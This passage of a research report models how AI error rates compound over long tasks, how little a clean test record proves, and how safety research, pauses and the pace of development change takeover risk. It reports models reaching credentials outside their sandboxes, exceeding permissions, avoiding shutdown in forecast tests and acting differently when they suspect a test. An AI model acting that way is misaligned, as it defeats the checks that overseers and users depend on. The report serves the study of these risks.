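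In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues for a much sharper rise. On this account, a model's architecture sets a critical depth of reasoning, between 19 and 31 steps in the twelve architectures tested, beyond which accuracy falls faster than exponentially and further training doesn't help. A limit that low for all tasks is hard to reconcile with the tests by Sinha and colleagues, in which GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. But they note that a sum can in theory be computed in parallel, so it may not require deep reasoning.

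### How correction lowers the rate

Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

Telling a model to check its work is less effective than building the check into the process. Sinha and colleagues found that instructions to self-verify did not fully stop self-conditioning, though removing the earlier turns from the model's view helped. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) tested a bug-fixing method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The method brought no improvement when it was written into the instructions, but success rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when a program enforced the same steps, validated the results and sent failures back for repair. The exception was weak models, which gained nothing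 from the enforced process.

Another check is to generate each step three times and take the majority answer. If each attempt independently fails with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability at most about 3ε². In Guo's example of 12 steps with a 3 percent error rate per step, this should reduce the chance of a wrong result from 31 percent to about 3 percent. The measured figure was 4.7 percent, because the attempts tended to contain the same mistakes.

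All of these methods depend on someone or something noticing the error while it can still be undone. An agent that writes faulty code can run a test and try again, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it. A model could therefore become much better at finishing tasks and still cause irreversible damage as often as before. Persistence might even increase the damage, if an agent keeps looking for ways around an obstacle and uses one that is forbidden.

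### When the chain formula is exact

Guo's thesis also shows how a changing error rate affects the formula 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If ε is the highest chance of an error at any step, given that all earlier steps were right, the formula gives an upper bound on the chance of a wrong final answer after n steps. With ε at 5 percent, this bound is 23 percent for 5 steps, 40 percent for 10 and 64 percent for 20. The formula is exact if every step has the same independent error rate and the model never corrects itself. If some steps have lower error rates, or the model corrects some of its errors, the true chance is below the bound.

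The formula gives a lower bound when the lowest chance replaces the highest, as in the work by Shen and colleagues. If the error rate per step lies between 1 and 5 percent, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is between 18 and 64 percent.

If ε is only an average, the formula doesn't bound the chance of failure. For an average error rate of 10 percent over ten steps, the formula gives a 65 percent chance of failure, but as with Bouke's ten agents, the actual chance could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. Published error rates are usually averages, so they don't determine how likely a long run is to fail.

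Guo adds a lower bound of 1 − (1 − ε/2)^n − 1/(n ln m), where n is the number of steps and m is the number of possible answers. With ε at 5 percent, 20 steps and ten possible answers, the bound is 38 percent. It applies to a specially constructed hard problem, so a model's error rate on ordinary problems could be far lower.

### Changes between model generations

METR's most recent update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, the model's time horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months. For comparison, METR put the horizon of GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.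 If a model's failure rate is constant within a task, each horizon corresponds to a particular chance of failing during an hour of human work.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | Chance of failing per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 1.7% |

The horizon grew about fortyfold in roughly a year and a half. The figures are only roughly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks. It had warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the earlier set, and the November update added much longer tasks. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected as not genuine at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes.

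Progress has also been uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An error rate from coding, where a computer can check the answer, may therefore greatly understate the error rate in work that requires judgment.

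A falling hazard per hour doesn't necessarily mean fewer failed tasks, because people give better models longer tasks. If they always choose tasks at the model's 50 percent horizon, the error rate per task stays at 50 percent in every generation, even though the models keep improving.

Most failures on METR's tasks are also harmless, so the figures are a poor measure of how often models do something dangerous. Developers measure that with separate safety tests. Anthropic, for example, places its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine them. The Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Claude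 Mythos 5.2.

A risk model that assumed a constant rate of 39 percent would have been badly wrong within a few months. The rate fell twelvefold between the first two of these AI models, then almost stopped falling. Three results are too few to show whether it will keep falling or has reached a floor. A rate of 3.1 percent is still high for repeated use. If the scenarios were independent, there would be about a 50 percent chance of at least one violation in 22 of them.

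OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even larger improvement on a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a very difficult or impossible task. The rate was 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Because the test covered a limited number of cases, GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be slightly above zero.

### Lower rates in tests and in use

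Safety tests are useful for prediction only if models behave similarly outside them. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

The effect could be large. If a model never breaks the rules when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes half of the test scenarios, a measured rate of 3.1 percent means that it breaks the rules in 6.2 percent of the others. If it recognizes 90 percent of the scenarios, the figure is 31 percent. In the extreme case, the whole fall from 39 to 3.1 percent could occur without any change in how the model behaves when it sees no sign of a test, if it went from recognizing none of the scenarios to recognizing 92 percent of them.

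No published result shows that this explains the fall, and better training may well account for most of it. A test could also overstate how reckless a model is in ordinary use, because the model may be more reckless when it treats its surroundings as fictional. Either way, a test result is weaker evidence about later behavior if the model often mentions that it may be in a test.

### Which departures raise the risk

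Assuming that the error rate measured on short tasks stays fixed understates the risk of long tasks if the rate rises with length or after earlier mistakes, as in the experiments by Zhao and by Sinha and colleagues. If models correct many of their errors, the assumption overstates the risk, but only of damage that they can undo. It is still unknown whether agents' hazards rise or fall during realistic tasks, because METR's data are compatible with both.

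Error rates have mostly fallen from one generation of models to the next, so today's rate probably overstates the rate for later models doing the same work under the same conditions. The total risk also depends on how much work people give the models. If dangerous errors became rarer as quickly as METR's time horizons lengthen, the rate per hour of work would fall to about a tenth each year. If the amount of work grew fivefold each year, the expected number of dangerous errors would halve annually, and the total over all time would be twice the first year's number. If the work grew twelvefold each year, the expected number would rise by about a fifth annually, even though each model was safer than the last.

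## Many unequal trials, and what a clean test record shows

Published error rates are usually averages over systems, tasks or users that differ from one another. Using such an average can give an accurate forecast for the next trial but a badly wrong one for the next hundred. These differences also limit what testers can conclude when a system passes every test.

### A mixture of reliable and unreliable systems

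Suppose half of all systems fail on 10 percent of trials and the other half on 0.1 percent, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. A randomly chosen system then has a 5.05 percent chance of failing on its first trial. If every trial carried that average rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 trials would be 1 − 0.9495^100, or 99.4 percent. The actual chance is

1 − (0.9^100 + 0.999^100)/2,

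or about 55 percent. By then nearly all the unreliable systems have failed, but only about a tenth of the reliable ones.

| Trials completed | Failure by then, fixed 5.05 percent | Failure by then, mixture | Hazard on the next trial, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 93% | 52% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 55% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 82% | 0.10% |

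The hazard falls fiftyfold over the first 100 trials, although no system has improved. The unreliable systems fail early, so most of those still running are reliable. Someone who saw only the overall failure rate might attribute the fall to learning or better safeguards. Zhao's objection to the falling hazards in METR's data relies on the same effect, with easy and hard tasks in place of reliable and unreliable systems.

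If each system has its own constant failure rate, using the average rate gives the correct chance of at least one failure in a single trial but overstates it for more trials. If the risk varies between trials instead, the average can give the exact chance. Suppose a single system gets a new task each time, and a coin toss decides whether the task carries a 10 percent or a 0.1 percent risk of failure. Every trial then has a 5.05 percent chance of failure, regardless of earlier results, so 99.4 percent is the correct chance of at least one failure in 100 trials.

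Mixtures can also produce the slowly falling hazards described earlier. If systems' error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the chance that a random system survives n trials is 1/(n + 1), so the hazards on successive trials are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In a mixture of constant rates, the chance of never failing equals the share of systems whose error rate is exactly zero.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics and coding problems

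The formula for at least one failure also gives the chance of at least one success. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this for language models by giving them up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The models are long outdated, but their results show how misleading an average can be.

| Model and problems | Solved on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Solved at least once | Prediction from the average rate |
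|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software issues | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | nearly 100% |
| Pythia-160M, mathematics | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 86% |

Brown and colleagues found that a power law described most of the curves but fitted some poorly. This was puzzling because the chance that k independent attempts at one problem all fail shrinks exponentially with k, much faster than a power law does.

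In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference. Using data from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls roughly as k^(−b). Once a model has solved most of the problems, this quantity is close to the share still unsolved. If b is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts only halve that share.

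The decline is slow because the model soon solves the easy problems, and the rest of the curve depends on a small group with tiny success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows k^(−b) exactly when the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). A smaller b means more of the problems are extremely hard.

Nobody can observe that part of the distribution directly. If a model fails all 10,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate might be one in 50,000 or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the whole distribution, including the number of problems with no successes. On artificial data, their method estimated b with about a tenth of the usual method's error. For real problems, long-range predictions still depend on the curve having the right shape where there are no observations.

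### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

In safety testing, the concern is usually a few queries with unusually high failure rates. A developer may test a model on thousands of queries before people send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the risk from the worst of those later queries.

One way to forecast rare unwanted behavior is to first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model shows the behavior in response. This probability can be above zero even if the model's first answer was harmless. Each p is then converted into a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, the highest scores from many distributions rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. A line fitted to the ten highest scores can therefore be extended to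 forecast the highest scores in a larger set of queries.

Running the same queries more often can't replace this extrapolation. Suppose a model fails in one run out of 10,000 on average. If every query has that same chance of failing on each run, running 1,000 queries 100 times each will almost certainly reveal a failure. If instead one query in 10,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do, the same 100,000 runs have only a 9.5 percent chance of revealing one.

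In one experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no sampled prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

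They also forecast how often a prompt would make the model choose a misaligned answer. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of more than 12,000. Ordinary queries largely determine the curve's shape, so a small error in the fit becomes a huge error at the extreme.

The method's accuracy at the scale of real use is unknown. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test set and assumed that the queries would be of the same kind. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from behavior in open-ended work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the worst-case risk on unseen queries, but its simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of its test set. *Training Agents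 to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training a model so that a small sample gives a more accurate forecast of its worst case.

### The rule of three

If a system has a small error rate ε, its first failure comes within about 3/ε trials 95 percent of the time. Testers can use the same relationship to bound an unknown error rate. If a system passes n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. If exactly one of the n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

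| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion |

For this reason, *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of AI agents, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition meant to show that damage occurs less than 1 percent of the time. Even after 2,995 clean trials, a widely used system could still have a serious problem. If it handled a million tasks a day, an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 failures daily.

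The probability that the true rate is below the 3/n bound depends partly on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent. In the mixture example, the rule gives an upper bound of 5.8 percent after 50 clean trials. But someone who knew there were only two kinds of system could be more than 99 percent sure that the rate was 0.1 percent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how much a clean record should change someone's mind. With 520 test prompts, a clean record is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. A test of this size may therefore miss a real safety improvement that halves a rare risk.

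A test that provokes the failure more effectively needs fewer trials. In Kaur's example, testers would elicit harm from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time, so a single clean result is nine times as likely with the safe model. If testers would succeed 90 percent of the time with both models, a clean result would be equally likely with either and wouldn't help them tell which one they have.

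### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Engineers faced the same problem with safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They ask what someone with no prior information about a constant failure rate should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their representation of complete ignorance, the chance of running for another t hours without failing is

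t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The formula has the same form as the one for systems with evenly spread error rates, because uncertainty about one system's rate is treated mathematically like a mixture of systems with different rates.

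Strong prior evidence could shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers usually have it. Anyone who concludes after only 1,000 hours of testing that software has an even chance of lasting a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand. A good development process provides some support for that belief. But if a method has produced an acceptable system ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds the next time is 11/12, or 92 percent, which is far below the confidence the aircraft requirement calls for.

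Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, the average time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing first finds the faults that often cause failures and leaves those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is another long run without failures.

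In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini said their basic message still held, but that they had never set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers allow far more simulated tests, so the quality of the simulation and the automatic checker matters more. For example, if a checker catches only one failure in ten, a clean record of n trials bounds the true error rate at about 30/n instead of 3/n.

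They also recommended collecting evidence that a program has no faults. A program with a 30 percent chance of being fault-free has at least a 30 percent chance of never failing because of a design fault, however long it runs. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) think machine learning systems are unlikely to be fault-free, because their failures are too easy to find.

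### Certifying agents over many steps

The rule of three bounds the risk on one trial, but an AI agent may be able to attempt a dangerous task many times. Some developers divide such a task into milestones and run the agent a few times from just before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what developers can conclude if the agent never reaches the next milestone in these runs.

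The result depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a task has k milestones, each try at a milestone counts as one attempt, and each attempt has a small chance p of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task within B attempts is about B × p^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

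Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If the success rates are equal across milestones, each is at most 8.8 percent at 97.5 percent confidence. At that upper limit, the probability of four successes in a row is about 0.006 percent. If the agent has to start over each time, the test record is enough to put the risk of completing the task below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10 attempts.

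The gap widens with more attempts. To show that the risk over a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, testers would need about 1,200 clean runs if the agent always starts over and about 16 million if it never does. An agent that can save files and notes may keep much of its progress, so testers who assume it always starts over could greatly understate the risk.

Both results require the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use never to exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened so far. The test can't establish this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which one hidden factor decides whether all attempts succeed or all fail. If that factor has a 1 percent chance of favoring the agent, each milestone has a 1 percent success rate in separate tests. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 0.01 percent, but the agent's chance of passing both is 1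 percent.

### Certifying a system after it changes

Developers often change an agent after testing it, for instance by adding a gate that blocks risky actions. Zhao, Xu and colleagues show how much of the old evidence still applies in *AGENT-RISK* (2026). They replay each recorded run up to the first point where the new rule would have made a difference. Runs with no such point keep their recorded outcome. If the gate would have ended the run, the record is enough if it includes whether the harm came before or after that point. But if the gate would have let the agent try something else, the record can't show what the agent would have done next.

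One experiment used records of 7,200 runs to assess two gates that let the agent retry. A gate qualified for approval only if harm occurred in at most 25 percent of runs and the agent still completed enough of its tasks. The table shows what could be concluded about harm before and after the blocked runs were rerun from saved states.

| Gate | Harm rate from records alone | Estimate after reruns | Harm rate in live test | Decision |
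|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 10.0–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many agent calls. Treating every blocked action as the end of the run would have put gate 1's harm rate at 24.45 percent and led to its approval.

Reruns are useful only if the saved states reproduce real conditions closely enough. Suppose the records leave 40 percent of runs unresolved, harm occurs in 15 percent of those, and the total harm rate is 16 percent against a limit of 25 percent. Suppose also that the test has a 5 percent risk of wrongly approving a change and a 90 percent chance of approving this one. By a lower bound that Zhao and colleagues prove, the test needs at least 19 reruns on average if the saved states are perfect. It needs at least 54 if errors in the saved states could shift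 the harm rate in reruns by 10 percentage points, and more than 1,000 if they could shift it by 20 points. At 22.5 points, no number of reruns is enough, because an error that large in 40 percent of runs could account for the entire 9-point gap between the total harm rate and the limit.

Replacing a model can make the old model's records useless for assessing the new one's risk. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 recorded runs, the original model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none. The replay did not show whether the new model was safer or more dangerous.

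### Correlated errors and a changing environment

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, with 50 wordings of each of 20 scenarios. If rewording never changes the result, the test has only 20 independent trials, and a clean record bounds the error rate at 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Kaur points out that the problem is worse if a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single strategy throughout. Every result then reflects that strategy, so more prompts add little new evidence.

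Correlation also weakens the case for backup systems. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program has an error rate of 0.5 percent, so multiplying the rates predicts that both fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs. Both fail on 0.25 percent, 100 times as often as predicted. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent took over a task from another, and both broke the rules four times as often as multiplying their separate rates would predict.

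A change in the environment can raise a model's failure rate without any change in the model. Bensalem and colleagues define this rate by weighting the model's errors according to how often each input occurs. Suppose a model fails on 10 percent of hard tasks and 0.1 percent of easy ones. If 1 percent of its tasks are hard, its overall failure rate is about 0.2 percent. If its success encourages people to use it for harder work and the share of hard tasks rises to 20 percent, the rate becomes about 2.1 percent.

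The safeguards can be part of the change. When Zhao and colleagues used an agent's instructions to tell it about a gate, the agent abandoned tasks more often than expected from records of runs without the announcement.

Testers can protect against a known change in the mix by testing each kind of task separately. If a system passes 3,000 hard tasks and 3,000 easy ones, the 0.1 percent bound holds for any mix of the two, provided the trials are independent and represent the tasks people will give it. The bound does not cover untested kinds of task, which an agent may encounter as soon as someone connects it to a new tool.

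## Models in which danger and protection change over time

Future AI systems may be more dangerous than today's and also better protected, and a model with a fixed error rate can't represent either change. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes both in its model of the takeoff from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. In this model, a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the lab first spends a year on safety research, the chance falls to 8 percent. The weight these figures deserve depends on the source of the 75 percent and on what happens after the takeoff.

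### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Gan follows a single AI lab. Its compute (the chips, data centers and electricity it runs) doubles every six months:

K = K₀ × 2^(t/6),

where t is the number of months since the takeoff began. The lab divides this compute among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, at a speed of

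dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where x is the share of compute in capability research. Because of the square root, the lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The factor φ(F) grows tenfold during the takeoff, because better models are better at developing their successors. Progress is therefore slow at first and then very fast. The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the rise in capability takes only about the last three.

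Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × [1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/0.05)],

where s is the share of compute in safety research and σ is how productive that research is. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab can study models that are already in use. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so that adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the danger. In the main scenario σ is 0.086 a month. At the usual 5 percent share, a month of research then removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, and each halving takes about eight months. With all the lab's compute in safety research, a halving takes 2.9 months.

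Knowledge is a stock because lessons from today's models also protect later ones. Each halving of the risk also takes as long as the last, however safe the systems already are. Cappelen and colleagues instead assume a "perfection barrier", where each improvement is harder than the one before.

### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard rate combines capability, speed and knowledge:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

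The state hazard, h(F), is the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, which arises because each stronger model has properties that nobody knows yet. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress gives a danger per month. Knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion.

If there is no safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard over the takeoff is

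H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

where t′(F) is the time the lab spends per unit of capability. Only the first integral depends on speed. A slower lab still has to make the same gains in capability, so its total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends longer exposed to the state hazard. For example, suppose a takeoff lasts a year, the state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the steps add 0.12 in total. The cumulative hazard is 0.24, for a 21 percent risk. Stretching the takeoff to two years raises the cumulative hazard to 0.36 and the risk to 30 percent.

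Safety research can reverse this result. Gan tests a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and raises the safety share to 25 percent, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. The table shows how the rule's effect depends on the productivity of safety research, which is expressed relative to the main scenario. Gan adjusts the hazards so that the full-speed risk is 75 percent in every row.

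| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with the compute limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| A quarter | 75% | 60% |
| Half | 75% | 40% |
| As in the main scenario | 75% | 16% |

The same slowdown adds 5 percentage points of risk if safety research achieves nothing and removes 59 points if it is as productive as the main scenario assumes. Because the actual productivity of safety research is unknown, the model can't show whether slowing down would reduce risk in reality.

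The effect of a pause also depends on its timing. Early in the takeoff, models are fairly safe and most of the danger is still ahead, so waiting a month adds little risk and the knowledge gained reduces much of the later risk. Late in the takeoff, the current model is already dangerous, so waiting adds more risk, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If a pause only postpones the rest of the path, and safety research continues at its usual share, an extra month of waiting lowers the risk before month 15.9 and raises it after that.

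A limit on the monthly hazard can also increase the total risk. If safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario, a lab that slows down to stay under Gan's limit falls 25 months behind, and its overall risk rises from 75 to 82 percent because the lower hazard lasts much longer. This comparison again keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent. Without that adjustment, the weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent, and the limit reduces it to 88 percent.

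### A year of safety research first

In the main scenario, a regulator promises that the hazard will not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents a foreign rival that would need about a year to catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. (A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.) Bringing it under the limit requires 5.8 halvings, which take at least 17.2 months at 2.9 months each. The lab has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the main scenario, 30 months is too short for the lab to keep both promises under any plan.

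The plan behind the 8 percent figure is called learn-then-replay. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and leaves capability where it is. It then follows the original 18-month path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The plan works as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario.

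| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay with some compute for customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8 percent risk in the second row is based on weaker safety research than the 75 percent risk in the first. Under Gan's equations, going at full speed with the weaker research would carry a risk of about 88 percent, so the plan reduces the risk by more than the difference between the two rows.

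Under the 12-month plan, customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13 percent, because AI services grow so quickly that five years of them are worth nearly 14 times as much as two years. Gan doesn't weight these services by the chance that a catastrophe ends them. The estimate therefore counts services under full speed that would probably never arrive, so the true loss from the plan is smaller.

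The plan also depends on early lessons remaining useful. If half of that knowledge loses its value during the takeoff, the 12-month plan works only if safety research is 7 percent more productive than in the main scenario. A later pause can then be better, especially if stronger models also make safety research more productive.

The rival here only sets a deadline and makes no decisions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that keeps developing AI and learns from the leader. In this model, a limit on the leader's monthly hazard lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the world's total risk. This happens because the limit slows the leader most near the end, which lets a less careful rival catch up when both have very capable systems.

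### The source of the 75 percent

The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States. Under one proposal, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would limit it. The group imagines assessors who expect a full-speed takeoff to last a year and a half and to carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think the limits could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will improve and how hard alignment will be.

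The example also converts the 40 percent into an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month. At that rate, three companies would reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If the limits stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same rate would give about 60 percent. The example's figures are therefore consistent only if the limits barely lengthen the takeoff.

Gan fits the model to both judgments, setting the overall level of hazard so that full speed gives a 75 percent risk and the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start gives 40 percent. The pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, but the knowledge gained cuts the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a risk of 40 percent. Treating the assessors' regime as a pause of this kind is Gan's own assumption.

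So the model provides no evidence that the full-speed risk is 75 percent or that safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes. Gan notes that other estimates are lower, including 25 percent by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. The choice of estimate affects some results more than others. If Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent and tightens the hazard limit in proportion, the productivity thresholds stay at 57 and 69 percent, because the final model still needs the same number of halvings.

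*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests a plan that moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing progress. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the plan reduces it to 51 percent, and if it is 25 percent, the plan reduces it to 14 percent. In both cases the plan removes about half of the cumulative hazard. The model determines that proportion, given how productive safety research is, but the full-speed risk comes from outside judgment.

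Conclusions about competition depend more on the assumed risk at full speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs race because each wants to win customers and bears only part of the danger it creates. Averaged over both orders of removing these causes, the contest for customers accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and 44 percent if it is 25 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed of the race.

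All four of Gan's papers use the same worked example, so their agreement about the size of the danger isn't independent confirmation.

### Danger after the takeoff

Gan's main scenario includes no hazard after the takeoff. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent figure also covers only the takeoff, but it doesn't imply that the period afterward is safe.

An appendix to Gan's paper gives a formula for the case in which the final model stays in use and its state hazard falls only through safety research, which continues at its usual share. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, the state hazard is 0.60 a month. Dividing this by the monthly growth rate of knowledge, 0.086, gives a further cumulative hazard of about 7, so catastrophe is almost certain in this case.

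The same formula changes the result for learn-then-replay. With safety research at 69 percent of its assumed productivity, the state hazard at the end of the plan is about 0.025 a month, and knowledge grows by 0.06 a month. The hazard still to come is therefore about 0.41, which raises the total risk from 8 to about 39 percent. The plan is still far better than full speed, but most of its risk now comes after the period that the 8 percent covers.

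Gan tests this case by keeping the total full-speed risk at 75 percent but moving much of it to the years after the takeoff. The limit on monthly hazard then lowers the risk by 52 percentage points instead of about 10, because it slows the lab mostly near the end, and knowledge gained at that point can reduce the risk throughout the long dangerous period that remains. The assumption about what follows the takeoff therefore affects both the size of the risk and which policy looks best.

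### When faster progress lowers the total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study technology in general over the long run. They argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high, which seems to contradict Gan's conclusion. If dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation means living with them indefinitely, a danger missing from the many earlier models that treated stagnation as perfectly safe.

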